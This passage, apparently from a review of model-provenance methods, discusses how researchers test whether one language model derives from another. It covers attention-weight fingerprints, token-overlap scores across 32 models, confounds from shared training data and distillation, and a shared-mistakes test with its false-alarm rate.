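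*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) has better, though not conclusive, statistical evidence for its claim that a model in Huawei's Pangu series derives from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It compares how the distribution of attention weights varies across the layers of twelve models. Most pairs of models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, and the correlation between Pangu and Qwen was a clear outlier. The method also found strong similarities in known cases of derivation, such as a Qwen model that its makers had converted into a mixture-of-experts design, which splits layers into parts and uses only some of them for each token.

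The other models provide a baseline, which the first Solar analysis lacked. But a summary of each layer discards most of the information in its weights, and the spectral signatures described earlier gave high scores to some unrelated models. A stronger test would match individual units or layers of Pangu and Qwen, as Zhu and colleagues did for StripedHyena.

### Claims of shared origin from outputs alone

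When a suspect model is available only through a service, an accuser has to rely on its outputs as evidence. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how reliable this evidence is, using 32 open models whose developers had documented how the models were related. They gave each model the same 250 prompts and recorded the 20 tokens it ranked highest as the next token, reading them from a layer close to the output. For each prompt, the score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 13 tokens, the score is $13/27 \approx 0.48$.

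Common words can appear on both lists whatever the prompt, so Wu and colleagues also calculated a corrected score that subtracts the average overlap between the two models' answers to different prompts.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
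| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models trained on the same data without sharing any weights scored higher than models that had inherited weights. Anyone who treated a score of 0.39 as proof of copying would therefore also accuse an independent developer who had used the same data.

The three same-data pairs all come from the Pythia family, so their similarity could have come from other shared features, such as the tokenizer. Wu and colleagues checked this with models that other organisations had trained on the same public text collection. When they compared final outputs, the Cerebras-GPT models had a corrected score of 0.35 with Pythia, despite having a different tokenizer and training recipe, while unrelated pairs scored 0.15. Two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training,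 when the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of factual questions.

Distillation also makes a model's base harder to identify. DeepSeek made a series of smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base of five of these models from a list of 33 candidates. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the best match was another of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had a different base but was also trained on R1's outputs.

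When Wu and colleagues removed the true base model from the list of candidates, the best match was still a relative from the same developer in all five cases. A search for the most similar model always returns a match, even when the true base isn't on the list. They recommend using the method to narrow down the candidates, and say it isn't meant as proof on its own.

A test based on shared mistakes does better. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently chooses a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely choose, and counts how often the suspect model chooses that same answer. Building the test requires the original model's logits, but running it requires only text from the suspect. In 770 comparisons involving 56 public models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

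An investigator who used the test to screen 1,000 unrelated models would still expect about ten false matches. The rate could be higher for models that share training data or a teacher, since they may have learned the same mistakes. Before accusing a developer on this evidence, the investigator would need to know how often the test flags independent models with a similar training history.
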